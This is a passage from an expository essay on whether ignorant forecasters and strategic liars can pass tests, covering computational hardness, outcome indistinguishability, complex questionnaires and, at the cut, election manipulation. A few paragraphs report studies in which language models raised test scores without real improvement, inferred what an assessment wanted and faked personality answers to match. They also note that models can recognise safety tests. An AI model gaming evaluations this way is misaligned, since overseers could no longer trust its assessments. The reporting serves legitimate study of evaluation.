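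The record begins with a claim, for example that the first player can force a win from a certain Hex position. Merlin's answers and Arthur's questions then alternate for *r* rounds, starting with an answer. Fortnow and Vohra use a proof system by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who built on earlier work by Fortnow and others. Arthur picks each question at random from an enormous number, *q*, of possibilities, at most *m* of which are bad. As long as Arthur avoids the bad questions, he rejects every false claim, and if the claim is true, only one series of answers will satisfy him.

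The forecaster fails if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Arthur would accept the proof.
2. The forecaster gave each of Arthur's questions a probability of at most 1/√*q*.
3. The forecaster gave Merlin's answers a combined probability of at most 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the claim.

The first condition resembles the requirement in the factoring test that the factors be correct. The third catches forecasters who didn't predict the right answers. The second protects honest experts. If the weather tends to produce bad questions, many different series of answers might satisfy Arthur, and an expert who correctly gave each of them a small probability would fail repeatedly. But an expert who knows that certain questions are likely gives them a high probability, and so passes under the second condition.

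If no question was likely, each bad one had a true probability of at most 1/√*q*. With *m* bad questions in each round, the chance that any of them comes up in *r* rounds is at most *mr*/√*q*. If none comes up, only one series of answers can satisfy Arthur, and if the expert gave that series a probability of at most 1/*n*, it will occur at most that often. The expert's chance of failing is therefore at most *mr*/√*q* + 1/*n*. For a claim of *n* = 1,000 digits, with a hundred rounds, a hundred bad questions in each and *q* = 10¹⁶, this bound is 0.0011.

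An ignorant forecaster has trouble passing when the claim is true, Merlin's answers are correct and Arthur's questions are truly random. The test's first condition then always holds. The second nearly always does, because a forecaster can give a probability above 1/√*q* to fewer than √*q* of the *q* questions, and a random question is very unlikely to be one of them. To pass, the forecaster has to make the third condition false by giving Merlin's correct answers a combined probability above 1/*n*.

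A forecaster that can do that can take Merlin's place. Someone could ask it random questions, as Arthur would, and draw the answers at random from its forecasts. If the claim is true, Arthur accepts about once in *n* attempts, so a few thousand attempts will almost certainly convince him of a claim with 1,000 digits. If the claim is false, he will almost certainly reject it every time. Anyone with such a forecaster could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

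This is a worst-case result, so a fast forecaster might fail only on rare claims. The random-prime version of the factoring test requires a stronger assumption, but it gives the tester a way to generate hard instances.

### A test that no computer program can game

A forecaster with enough time can pass any of these tests, and any other computable test with a fixed deadline. If the forecaster rounds all probabilities, it has only finitely many strategies, and a program can try each one against every possible sequence. Hu and Shmaya therefore consider tests without a deadline, in which the tester can fail the forecaster on any day. They proved that one such test defeats every strategy a computer program can carry out, however long the program takes.

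Their test applies the diagonal idea to a list of all programs, numbered from 0. With ε again set at 5%, the tester looks for a bad sequence of *m* + 11 days for program *m*. There are 2^(*m*+11) sequences of that length, and the probabilities the program gives them add up to 1, so at least one of them gets no more than 1/2^(*m*+11). If the program randomises, the same is true of its average forecasts. When the weather follows this sequence, the tester fails any forecaster who gave it a probability below ε/2^(*m*+1).

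An honest expert has a chance of at most ε/2 of failing because of program 0's sequence, ε/4 because of program 1's, ε/8 because of program 2's, and so on. These add up to at most ε, so the expert passes the test with probability at least 95%. Program *m* has less than a 2% chance of passing on its own bad sequence, because it passes only if its random draws give that sequence more than fifty times its average probability, which happens less than one time in fifty.

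The tester works on all the programs on the list in parallel, doing a little each day. Taking them one at a time wouldn't work, because some programs run forever without producing a forecast, and a tester who waited for one of these to finish would never reach the next. The tester can't weed them out in advance either, because Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop (the halting problem). When the search for a bad sequence succeeds, the tester checks the old records against it and fails the forecaster late if necessary. A program that never stops causes no harm, because it can't produce forecasts either.

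Delay also lets the test run in linear time. On day *n*, the tester looks only at records that end within the first √*n* days and spends at most √*n* steps on each, for about *n* steps in all. But if detecting a failure takes a million steps, the tester may not announce it until day 10¹², about 2.7 billion years later. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle, but it is of no practical help to a tester.

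Hu and Shmaya also found that a forecaster would have enough computing power to game such a test if it could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether any given program will stop. This forecaster could pass any fair computable test with a probability arbitrarily close to the honest expert's guaranteed minimum.

An ordinary forecaster might choose a strategy that is good enough for a 100-day test but leaves no good way to continue to day 1,000. The forecaster needs a strategy that can be extended forever. For any strategy so far, a program can search for a future day by which every extension has failed. The program stops if the strategy is a dead end and runs forever if it isn't. The oracle determines whether the program will stop, so a forecaster with the oracle can always avoid dead ends.

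A tester whose test is an ordinary program can therefore defeat all ordinary programs, but not a forecaster one level above them. Hu and Shmaya show that the pattern repeats if the tester has an oracle too. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) gives a related result for programs whose loops all have a limit set before they start. A computer program can do about as well in the long run as every predictor of this kind, but only if it isn't of this kind itself.

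Calibration has a similar limit. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra's theorem about countable collections of checks doesn't guarantee that a computer could run the forecasting scheme. V'yugin's *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) showed that no universal randomised forecasting algorithm can satisfy all efficient checks that use both the outcomes and the forecasts.

### Letting the tester ask more questions

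In all these tests the tester sees only the forecasts the forecaster actually makes. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied how much more computing a predictor needs when the tester can ask for other forecasts too. Their example is a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. A medical board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board can't tell which it has.

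A program can pass the test even if its forecasts differ from the true probabilities. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell them apart. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival will pass.

The researchers compare four levels of access. At the first, the board sees only the files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's predictions for those patients. At the third, it can also query the program about any patient, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code. At the first two levels, a program of size about *s*/ε² can satisfy every board of size *s*, however complicated the real process is. Here ε is the largest advantage over guessing that the board is allowed. If ε is 0.1, the program is about a hundred times the size of the board, up to a constant factor.

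At the two higher levels, under plausible assumptions about hard problems, no polynomial in *s* and 1/ε is always enough. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query those programs. Query access raises the computing power a predictor needs without requiring the auditor to have as much.

### What nature has to do

The factoring test takes little computation to run because the tester never factors anything. The forecaster has to commit to a forecast before the weather reveals the factors, and the tester then only has to multiply them. In the interactive-proof test, the weather provides Merlin's answers in the same way. Each test exposes ignorant forecasters only if the weather does provide these factors or answers.

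| Test | Forecasters it defeats | What nature does to expose them | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | All with running time *t*(*n*) | Follows a sequence that takes longer than *t*(*n*) to compute | None |
| Factoring | All that run in polynomial time | Produces a number, then its factors | Factoring has no fast algorithm |
| Interactive proof | All that run in polynomial time | Produces a true claim, then correct answers to random questions | Some PSPACE problems have no fast algorithm, even a randomised one |
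| Hu and Shmaya | All computer programs | Follows a computable sequence for a while, then tosses fair coins | None |

Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that their proofs require nature to be able to behave in complicated ways. Real weather doesn't encode thousand-digit numbers followed by their factors, so almost everyone would pass the factoring test, including forecasters who know nothing. In the journal version, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) claim only that an efficient forecaster can't always fool the test independently of nature. In the 2006 report, they had gone further and suggested that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting algorithms. That doesn't follow, because the calibration tests that people actually use remain easy to game.

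The tests can also require a lot of computation from the honest expert. After 8051 appears, an expert who knows that its factors will follow has to give probabilities for 97 and 83 before they appear in the weather. With a thousand-digit number, the expert must either factor it or already know the primes. Hu and Shmaya acknowledge a similar imbalance in their main setting, where the ignorant forecaster must be a computer program but the expert need not be. Their results still hold if the tester only has to pass experts who forecast computable processes, in which case the expert can be a program too. Fortnow and Vohra's polynomial-time limit is harder to apply to both sides. Chung, Lui and Pass proved in *Can theories be tested?* (2013) that this limit fails to protect the tester when nature also runs in polynomial time.

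## Do these tests still work when nature and the honest expert are computationally limited?

In the factoring test, nature can follow any process, and the honest expert can state the true odds no matter how long they take to compute. Chung and colleagues consider a nature that is a polynomial-time program. It generates the weather in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the record, and it can make random draws. They prove in their main theorem that a polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing about this program can pass any complete polynomial-time test with high probability.

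This guarantee is weaker than Sandroni's because it covers only weather that an efficient program could produce, not every sequence. But the difference doesn't help a tester who thinks a computer could efficiently simulate the real weather.

The diagonal test is compatible with the theorem. A tester with *n*³ steps may be able to construct weather that defeats every forecaster with *n*² steps, but a forecaster with *n*⁴ steps can construct the same weather and predict it. The factoring test is harder to reconcile with the theorem, because it was supposed to defeat all polynomial-time forecasters.

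### What the honest expert knows

The random-prime version of the factoring test seems to contradict the theorem. Nature can draw two primes and multiply them in polynomial time, yet a fast ignorant forecaster almost certainly fails if factoring is hard. Both results can be true if they assume different things about the honest expert.

Fortnow and Vohra don't limit the honest expert's computing time. Once the product has appeared, an expert who knows how nature draws its primes, but not which ones it drew, has to factor the product to state the true odds. If the product has 2,048 bits, an expert limited to polynomial time will fail just as an ignorant forecaster does. The factoring test is therefore not complete for efficient experts, so a theorem about tests that are complete in that sense doesn't apply to it.

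The conflict also disappears if nature has no private memory. Suppose nature works out the odds of rain each evening from the public record alone. An expert with a copy of nature's program can then always state the right odds in polynomial time. But this nature can't produce a large random product followed by its factors, because it would have to factor the product itself.

An expert who has been given the primes, however, passes easily while the ignorant forecaster still fails, as in the identity check with two secret primes. Hardness can therefore protect a test of forecasters if the expert has private information that the outcomes later reveal. It doesn't separate someone who understands how the weather works from someone who doesn't if both see the same record and have the same computing power. Chung and colleagues also study other definitions of completeness and soundness, inspired by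 interactive proofs, and report positive and negative results for them.

### Finding a winning mixture quickly

Sandroni's proof shows that the ignorant forecaster has a winning mixture of rules, but not how to find it. The search is much smaller if nature is an efficient program. For a test of 1,024 days, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible weather sequences, but only 2,046 programs of one to ten binary digits. If the forecaster lists all programs of up to log₂ *n* digits for a test of *n* days, the list will include any particular program once *n* is large enough.

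A method called multiplicative weights can search such a list. Chung and colleagues give it as a keyword of their forecasting paper. Chung, Lui and Pass, in *From Weak to Strong Zero-Knowledge and Applications*, use it to make a different minimax argument efficient, one about cryptographic protocols. Applied to forecasting, the method would work like this:

1. Give every program on the list the same weight, and treat the weights as odds. Drawing a program at these odds and running it is itself an efficient process.
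2. Since the test is complete, an efficient expert who knows this process has a forecasting rule that is likely to pass. Save that rule.
3. Simulate the rule against each program on the list. Raise the weights of the programs against which it often fails, relative to the others.
4. Repeat with the new weights. After enough rounds, pick one of the saved rules at random and use it for the whole test.

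If the rules keep failing against some program, that program's weight grows until the next rule has to perform well against it. With *N* programs and *T* rounds, the final mixture's chance of passing against any one program is at most √(ln *N* / 2*T*) below the expert's. For 2,046 programs, about 1,500 rounds reduce this maximum gap to five percentage points.

The second step could become slower with each round because each process depends on all the earlier rules. Chung and colleagues solve the corresponding problem in cryptography with a single procedure that takes a description of its current opponent as input. The forecaster would similarly need one expert procedure that works for any description of nature.

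This method runs in polynomial time, so a tester can't treat the polynomial-time limit as a proof of security. But it doesn't give anyone a practical way to pass an unfamiliar test. A 100-bit program joins the list only when the test lasts 2¹⁰⁰ days, and any serious weather model is far longer than 100 bits.

### Building a predictor by correcting its faults

An ignorant forecaster starts with no data, but the predictors that Dwork and colleagues study, such as the program that estimates patients' chances of survival, can learn from past cases. The researchers' algorithm starts with a crude predictor and corrects it whenever a test can distinguish the predictor's simulated outcomes from real ones.

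Suppose 60% of patients smoke and 30% of smokers survive, but the program gives every patient a 50% chance of survival. One test accepts a file if the patient smoked and survived. It accepts 30% of the simulated files and 18% of the real ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the largest gap allowed, ε, is ten points, the program fails. The algorithm then lowers the forecast for smokers by ε, to 40%, which reduces the gap to six points.

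The number of corrections has a limit that doesn't depend on how complicated nature is. Consider the average squared difference between the program's forecasts and the true probabilities. Moving the forecasts by ε in the direction that a failed test indicates changes this average by at most

−2ε × ε + ε² = −ε².

The average is at most 1/4 when every forecast is 50%, and it can't fall below zero. The algorithm therefore stops after at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 25 in this example. The final program consists of the first forecast, up to 25 tests, and some arithmetic to combine them, so its size is roughly proportional to the size of the tests.

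Corrections enlarge the program more if the tests can query it about other patients, because a new program that includes such a test needs a copy of the old program for every query. With ten queries per test, each correction makes the program about ten times as large, so 25 corrections could multiply its size by 10²⁵. The general bound on the program's size, for tests of size *s* that make *q* queries, is *s* × *q*^O(1/ε²), where O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε².

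Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose each file describes a network of people, and the outcome depends on how many groups of ten in it all know one another. Theorists believe that the time needed to count groups of *k* people grows roughly like the number of people raised to a power proportional to *k*. A tester can check the answer for groups of ten with much less work:

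- For each person, ask the predictor how many groups of nine there are among that person's acquaintances.
- Add up the answers and divide by ten, since this counts every group of ten once for each member.

Other tests check the predictor's answers about groups of nine by asking about groups of eight, and so on down to groups small enough for the tester to count without help. Each test is quick, but a predictor that passes them all must be able to count groups of ten. The full construction turns the counts into yes-or-no outcomes and allows for occasional wrong answers.

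The honest expert has to count the groups too. Dwork and colleagues observe that passing these tests takes about as much computation as working out the real outcomes. Query access can therefore stop an impostor who uses much less computation than honest prediction requires, but not one with as much computing power as the expert. In this example, nature can also run in polynomial time for any fixed group size. To show that no polynomial-time predictor can pass, Dwork and colleagues use a nature that takes exponential time.

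Unlike ignorant forecasters, these predictors need data, as Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) make explicit in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*. The learner receives examples drawn at random from the same population as the cases on which it will later be judged, whereas an ignorant forecaster has no examples in advance, and weather patterns may change at any time. The number of examples the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so squaring the number of tests roughly doubles the data.

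The standard for passing also differs. In an ordinary forecasting test, a higher chance of passing is always better, and the ignorant forecaster only has to match the lowest chance any honest expert would have. Dwork and colleagues' predictor instead has to make each test accept as often as real outcomes do. If a test accepts more often when two groups of patients have similar survival rates, a predictor that hides a real difference between the groups will pass too often, and the tester will notice.

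### Tests larger than the predictor

Without queries, the corrected program is larger than the tests it satisfies, so a tester might win by using a test larger than the predictor. This works if the predictor's size is fixed in advance, because some natures are too complicated for any predictor of that size, but a test about *n* times as large can compute them, where *n* is the length of a file.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, reverse the order by taking nature as given and then choosing the predictor's size. They prove that for any exponent *k*, there is a size *s* such that some predictor of size *s* passes every test of size up to *s*ᵏ. They call such a predictor a supersimulator and note that its existence was already implicit in the 2020 work on outcome indistinguishability.

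The argument about corrections shows why this is possible. We start with a small predictor of size *s* and look for faults using tests of size up to *s*ᵏ. If a test exposes a fault, we add it to the predictor, which grows to about *s*ᵏ, and search again with tests up to the *k*th power of the new size. Each correction reduces the average squared difference by at least ε², so the search stops after at most about 1/ε² corrections. The final predictor satisfies tests far larger than itself, up to the *k*th power of its size.

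The predictor may have become enormous by then. Its size can be raised to the *k*th power up to 1/ε² times, which gives a bound of roughly *n* to the power *k*^(1/ε²). Even if the tests' size is only the square of the predictor's (*k* = 2) and ε is 0.1, the exponent is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This is a worst-case bound, and the predictor can also be tiny. In the earlier example of patients whose fates no feasible computation can tell apart, a program that always predicts 50% needs no corrections.

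The theorem also covers only a single random case. A tester's advantage can grow in proportion to the number of cases, so a limit of 0.1 per case guarantees nothing once the tester has ten cases. The right predictor also depends on nature, so an ignorant forecaster wouldn't know which one to use. Supersimulators show that a test's size alone doesn't make it safe, but for these reasons they don't provide a way to cheat in a long forecasting test.

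### When calibration is hard

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, provide evidence on the other side. They study weak calibration, a smoothed version of calibration. An ordinary calibration test with steps of ten percentage points rounds a forecast of 34% to 30% and one of 36% to 40%, so a small change can move a forecast into a different group. Weak calibration instead divides each forecast between the nearest steps, so a forecast of 33% counts 70% towards the 30% group and 30% towards the 40% group. Because a small change in the forecast changes these weights only slightly, a forecaster can achieve weak calibration without randomising.

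Hazan and Kakade proved that a fast algorithm for weak calibration at fine precision could be used to find approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Theorists believe that no fast algorithm can find one in every game, even approximately. The proof turns a game into a forecasting problem:

1. Each day, the forecaster announces a probability for every combination of the two players' moves.
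2. Each player reads the forecast and chooses a nearly best reply to what it implies about the other player.
3. The two moves are that day's outcome, and the forecaster uses them for the next forecast.

Calibrated forecasts match how the players respond to them. For a typical forecast, each player's strategy is then close to a best reply to the other's, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium.

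Suppose two players each have ten moves, giving 100 possible outcomes, and payoffs range from 0 to 1. For Hazan and Kakade's bound to guarantee that neither player could gain more than 0.1 by switching, the forecasts must be precise to about one part in ten billion.

The theorem also doesn't imply that weak calibration is hard for forecasts of rain. It rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in both the number of outcomes and the precision, and rain has only two outcomes. With two outcomes, the forecaster only has to find where a function of one variable crosses zero, which can be done quickly by repeatedly halving an interval. The number of possible forecasts grows rapidly with the number of outcomes. If each probability is a multiple of 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes and about 4 × 10¹³ for a hundred.

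Randomising can make the task easier. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) distinguishes forecasters who can use the minimax theorem, which gives problems solvable in polynomial time, from those who must find a fixed point, a forecast that reproduces itself. Continuous kinds of calibration require finding fixed points, which is the harder problem.

In Hazan and Kakade's construction, the players, unlike the weather, respond to the forecast. A forecast of their moves is correct only if they would still make those moves after reading it, so even an expert who knows exactly how they respond has to find an equilibrium. As in the factoring test, the honest expert faces the same hard problem as the ignorant forecaster.

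### What a realistic test can demand

Most real forecasting tests use a limited record and simple arithmetic. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025), a follow-up to the work on supersimulators, shows that such tests can detect little in a related setting. A tester sees a few random cases with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether the rule behind the labels has some property. If a fast test can decide this, the property essentially depends only on the average label within easily recognised categories, such as the survival rate among smokers over sixty. The number of categories can be very large, but it doesn't depend on the number of possible cases.

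Calibration tests also compare averages within categories, and there are already fast strategies for passing them without any knowledge. A tester could use a less common test for which nobody has published a strategy. The general method based on lists of programs would be far too slow to help the forecaster, but somebody could still find a shortcut for that particular test. The tester would be relying on obscurity, without the decades of failed attacks that support the assumption that factoring is hard.

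A tester can do more with query access, at least when the forecaster is a program that can answer questions about cases that never occur. The tester can then force an impostor to do roughly as much computation as an honest predictor, which is useful if the main concern is that someone has replaced a computationally demanding model with an imitation that needs much less computation.

A tester could also supply the hard problem, for example by mixing encoded products of large primes into the events to be forecast and giving the primes to the experts beforehand. Ignorant forecasters would then fail and experts would pass. But the test would only detect who had received the primes, which the tester could learn more easily by asking for a password.

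## Can a questionnaire be too complex for a liar to answer well?

The ignorant forecaster can plan a strategy because the tester has announced the rule for passing. Many testers, such as employers and admissions committees, keep their rule secret. *Complex Questionnaires*, by the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2014), studies how much protection against lying such testers can get from questions whose answers depend on one another in complicated ways.

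In the model, everyone has a profile, such as a set of academic interests, which the tester can't check. The tester wants to accept people with certain profiles and reject everyone else. Each person answers the same list of yes/no questions, and the tester accepts a set of answers if and only if an honest person with an acceptable profile would give it. The questions must separate acceptable profiles from unacceptable ones, so honest people always get the right verdict.

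A liar ignores their own profile and only tries to produce an accepted pattern. The liar doesn't know which patterns the tester accepts, but notices some of the rules that all accepted patterns obey. The liar's rank, *d*, limits how complicated the rules they notice can be.

- A liar of rank 0 notices only answers that never vary, such as "everyone accepted said yes to question 4".
- A liar of rank 1 also notices when one answer fixes another, as in "everyone accepted who said no to question 1 said yes to question 3".
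- A liar of rank 2 also notices when two answers together fix a third, and so on for higher ranks.

The liar then picks at random among the patterns that obey these rules. If there are 12 such patterns and the tester accepts 4 of them, the liar passes with probability 1/3.

### Three questions about books

Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a committee looking for scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the committee asks about each field directly, it accepts the four of the eight possible answer patterns that have at least two yeses. No field has the same answer in all four, so a liar of rank 0 notices nothing and passes half the time. A liar of rank 1 notices that a no to one field always goes with a yes to the other two. Only the four accepted patterns obey that rule, so this liar always passes.

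The committee could instead ask whether the scholar knows each of three books: Richard Posner's *Sex and Reason* (law and economics), Lawrence Friedman's *The Book Club Murder* (law and history), and Robert Fogel's *Which Road to the Past?* (economics and history). The example assumes that scholars know a book if and only if they are interested in both its fields. A scholar interested in all three fields then says yes three times, one interested in exactly two says yes once, and everyone else says no three times.

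The rule that helped the liar of rank 1 no longer works, because no single answer determines another. After a yes to the first book, for example, the other two answers may both be yes or both be no. That liar must again guess among eight patterns, four of which pass. But every accepted pattern has an odd number of yeses, so any two answers determine the third, and a liar of rank 2 always passes.

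The committee can do better by adding four questions, each true of only one acceptable profile, such as "law and economics but not history". A yes to one of these determines every other answer, so a liar of rank 1 who says yes to one ends up with an accepted pattern. But the liar may say no to all four. No single answer then determines any of the answers about books, so eight more patterns are possible, all wrong. The liar passes with probability 4/12, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no questionnaire can lower this probability.

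| Questionnaire | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fields | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three books | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three books and four single profiles | 1/32 | 1/3 | 1 |

More questions don't always help. Suppose the committee asks only about *Sex and Reason* and two of the single profiles, "law and history but not economics" and "economics and history but not law". A liar of rank 1 then passes with probability 3/4. If the committee also asks who is interested in all three fields, the probability rises to 4/5, because the new question splits one accepted pattern into two and adds no wrong pattern the liar might choose.

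### Why the liar's chances fall so fast

Glazer and Rubinstein prove two main results about the best questionnaire against a liar of a given rank:

1. The liar's chance of success depends only on the number of acceptable profiles, *n*. The tester can phrase the questions so that everyone with an unacceptable profile says no throughout, so it makes no difference how many such profiles there are.
2. For any fixed rank, this chance falls towards zero extremely fast as *n* grows.

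The second result relies on questions that look unrelated. To stop a liar of rank 1, the tester chooses questions so that every pair has all four combinations of yes and no answers among the acceptable profiles. To stop a liar of rank *d*, every set of *d* + 1 questions must have all possible combinations among those profiles. Then no *d* answers determine another, so the liar detects no relationship between the questions and has to guess among all 2ᴸ patterns of answers, where *L* is the number of questions. At most *n* of these patterns pass.

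Suppose there are six acceptable profiles, A to F, and ten questions, each true only of A and a different pair of the others. Someone with profile A says yes to all ten, someone with any of the other five profiles says yes to four, and everyone else says no to all ten. A liar of rank 1 faces 1,024 possible answer patterns and passes with probability 6/1,024, or about 0.6%.

Moura's *Covering Arrays and Extremal Set-Partition Systems* explains that, for liars of rank 1, the largest possible number of such questions is the number of ways to choose ⌊*n*/2⌋ − 1 things from *n* − 1. Ten profiles allow 126 questions, which leaves the liar less than one chance in 10³⁶. Twenty profiles allow 92,378, far more than anyone would answer, but thirty questions are enough to reduce the liar's chance to about one in 50 million if they are chosen so that every acceptable profile gets at least one yes.

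For higher ranks, Glazer and Rubinstein use a 1973 theorem by Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer that the number of suitable questions still grows exponentially with *n*. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of questions, so the liar's chance falls doubly exponentially. A tester can write such questionnaires in practice, because *Explicit construction of exponential sized families of k-independent sets* (1986) gives a recipe based on error-correcting codes.

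The protection disappears abruptly if the tester underestimates the liar. In the example with six profiles, a liar of rank 2 always passes. In general, a liar of rank *n* − 1 can pass any questionnaire with *n* accepted patterns, because at most *n* − 1 well-chosen answers are enough to tell those patterns apart and determine the remaining answers.

A low rank is also an odd limit to assume for a computer. With 126 questions, there are about 2.6 million ways to answer any three of them. A program with access to the accepted patterns could quickly cross off every combination that occurs in one of them, and the remaining combinations would give all the rules that a liar of rank 2 notices. The program would still need to find a complete pattern that obeys the rules, which is NP-hard in general when rules link three answers, but the model's liars can do this without effort. They fail because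 of what they can't observe, so more computing time would not help them.

### Copying an accepted answer

A program with access to the accepted patterns could submit one of them without looking for rules. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that a liar can't do this. They compare the liar to an uninvited party guest who notices that everyone in a white uniform also wears a navy emblem, but who can't reproduce any one guest's outfit in every detail. The assumption is plausible for somebody who has only heard gossip about successful candidates.

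If the assumption fails, a liar with one leaked answer pattern is certain to pass, however complex the questionnaire is. The tester can't simply refuse patterns that have come up before, because honest people with the same profile give the same answers. In the example with six profiles, at most six honest people could pass. The tester can instead write new questions for each candidate, which makes old answers useless to someone who only copies them.

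A language model trained on many accepted answers is a hard case for this defence, because it may have memorised some of them and may also have learned enough to produce suitable answers to new questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily training can raise a score without having the wider effect that the tester wants. In its experiments on older Claude models, training on cases like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

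The acceptance rule determines whether examples of accepted answers help a program generate new ones. *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (2012) studies programs that see random accepted answers and have to produce more with roughly the same probabilities. An algorithm can do this in only slightly more than polynomial time if the rule accepts anyone who matches at least one of *s* descriptions, each of which lists required answers to some of the questions. Glazer and Rubinstein's questionnaires use this kind of rule, with one description for each accepted pattern.

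For rules made of many conditions, each linking three answers, the same work gives evidence that examples don't help. The argument uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message. Someone who has seen a thousand signed messages still can't sign a new one. A tester could use this to stop a model that has learned from past answers, but honest candidates would need the secret key too. The test would then only detect who has the key, like the identity check with two secret primes.

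### Working back to the profile wanted

Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that the liar sees only patterns of yes and no, and never asks what kind of person would give them. They acknowledge that a liar who could infer the profiles behind the answers would probably work out whom the tester wants, and could then answer as such a person would. A scholar interested only in law might realise that all three books cross disciplines, pretend to be interested in economics too, and say yes only to *Sex and Reason*. The scholar doesn't need to know which patterns are accepted, and new questions don't prevent this strategy.

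"Are you interested in both law and economics?" reveals what the committee is looking for, while a book title reveals it only to someone who knows the book. Using titles may hide the purpose from a candidate who has read little, but not from a language model that learned about the books in training. The purpose of many AI evaluations is also easy to guess, since a model that recognises a safety test can infer that the tester wants a safe system.

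Recent experiments suggest that language models can infer which profile an assessment favours from its purpose, then choose answers to match. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 1,000 everyday situations for each of three traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In each situation, the model chose one of four responses, two of which were typical of the trait. The instructions described the assessment's purpose but not which answers would help.

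When the assessment was for a job at a psychological treatment centre, most models chose fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic responses than under neutral instructions. When it was for a senior job that involved decisions harmful to employees, most chose more of them. The results for psychopathy were less consistent. When the researchers told the models outright to appear ruthless, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points.

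The models only had to move their scores in the right direction, whereas the liar in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2014 model has to get every answer right. What the questions measured was also fairly obvious. Even so, the models adjusted hundreds of answers to fit a profile that nobody had named, which Glazer and Rubinstein assume liars cannot do.

Disguised questions may do better. Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. One of their two checks for faking was an overclaiming questionnaire, which asks people how familiar they are with various things, some of which don't exist. Without coaching, ChatGPT didn't consistently outperform the humans, but coaching lowered its overclaiming scores. Advice about a test spreads easily, so this kind of disguise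 protects the tester less once the liar gets that advice.

### Announcing the rule and relying on confusion

Some testers have to publish their conditions. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) considers liars who know all the conditions but have a limited method of searching for answers that satisfy them. They start from their true answers and look for a condition of the form "if X, then Y" that these answers violate. They leave X alone and change the answer in Y. If the new answers still violate some condition, they return to their true answers and try another change, until they find one that works or give up.

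Suppose a tester wants people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to three scenarios. If the tester announces that all three answers must be the same, everyone knows how to pass. The tester can instead arrange the scenarios in a circle and announce that whenever two successive answers differ, the next answer must match the second of the two. Only three equal answers satisfy this condition, but it doesn't help a liar find them. Someone whose true answers are positive, negative, negative will change the second one to positive. The result also violates the condition, and someone for whom those answers were true would change the first one to negative. Each of the six mixed patterns leads to another mixed pattern, forming what Glazer and Rubinstein call a "circle of lies".

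For some goals, the tester can't keep out liars without forcing some deserving candidates to lie. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021), a programme director wants candidates with consistent preferences, so that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. Any conditions that keep out every inconsistent candidate also reject some consistent candidates who tell the truth, although these candidates can find a lie that gets them accepted. Such a test lacks completeness in the sense used here.

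Glazer and Rubinstein tested announced rules on people who had taken a course in game theory. The participants answered three questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred cheese cake or chocolate cake. They then saw a list of conditions for entering a lottery and answered again. In an experiment designed to trap undeserving participants in a circle of lies, 81% of those whose true answers met the conditions gave acceptable answers the second time, but so did 34% of the others. Random guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns were acceptable.

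The rule made lying harder for people, but a computer could have checked all eight patterns immediately. Rubinstein notes that fully rational candidates could all game such a system. Longer questionnaires have too many patterns to check one by one. Glazer and Rubinstein cite earlier work by Morton Kamien and Eitan Zemel that connects lying with a theorem by Stephen Cook. The theorem implies that finding yes/no answers that satisfy an arbitrary list of conditions is NP-hard, though this is only worst-case hardness.

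## How was NP-hardness meant to protect elections from strategic voting?

An election is also a kind of questionnaire, in which voters report preferences that nobody can check. A voter can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences, which is called manipulation. As in forecasting, researchers turned to computational hardness after an impossibility theorem ruled out simpler protection.

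### A small election and a general theorem

Under the Borda rule, each voter ranks all the candidates. With four candidates, a ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second, one to its third and none to its last, and the candidate with the most points wins. Suppose five voters have these true preferences:

| Voter | First (3) | Second (2) | Third (1) | Last (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
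| 1 | B | C | A | D |
| 2 | C | B | A | D |
| 3 | B | A | C | D |
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 5 | A | B | C | D |

If everyone votes sincerely, B wins with 11 points, ahead of A with 10, C with 9 and D with 0. But voter 5 can make A win by submitting the ranking A, D, C, B. The scores are then 10 for A, 9 each for B and C, and 2 for D.

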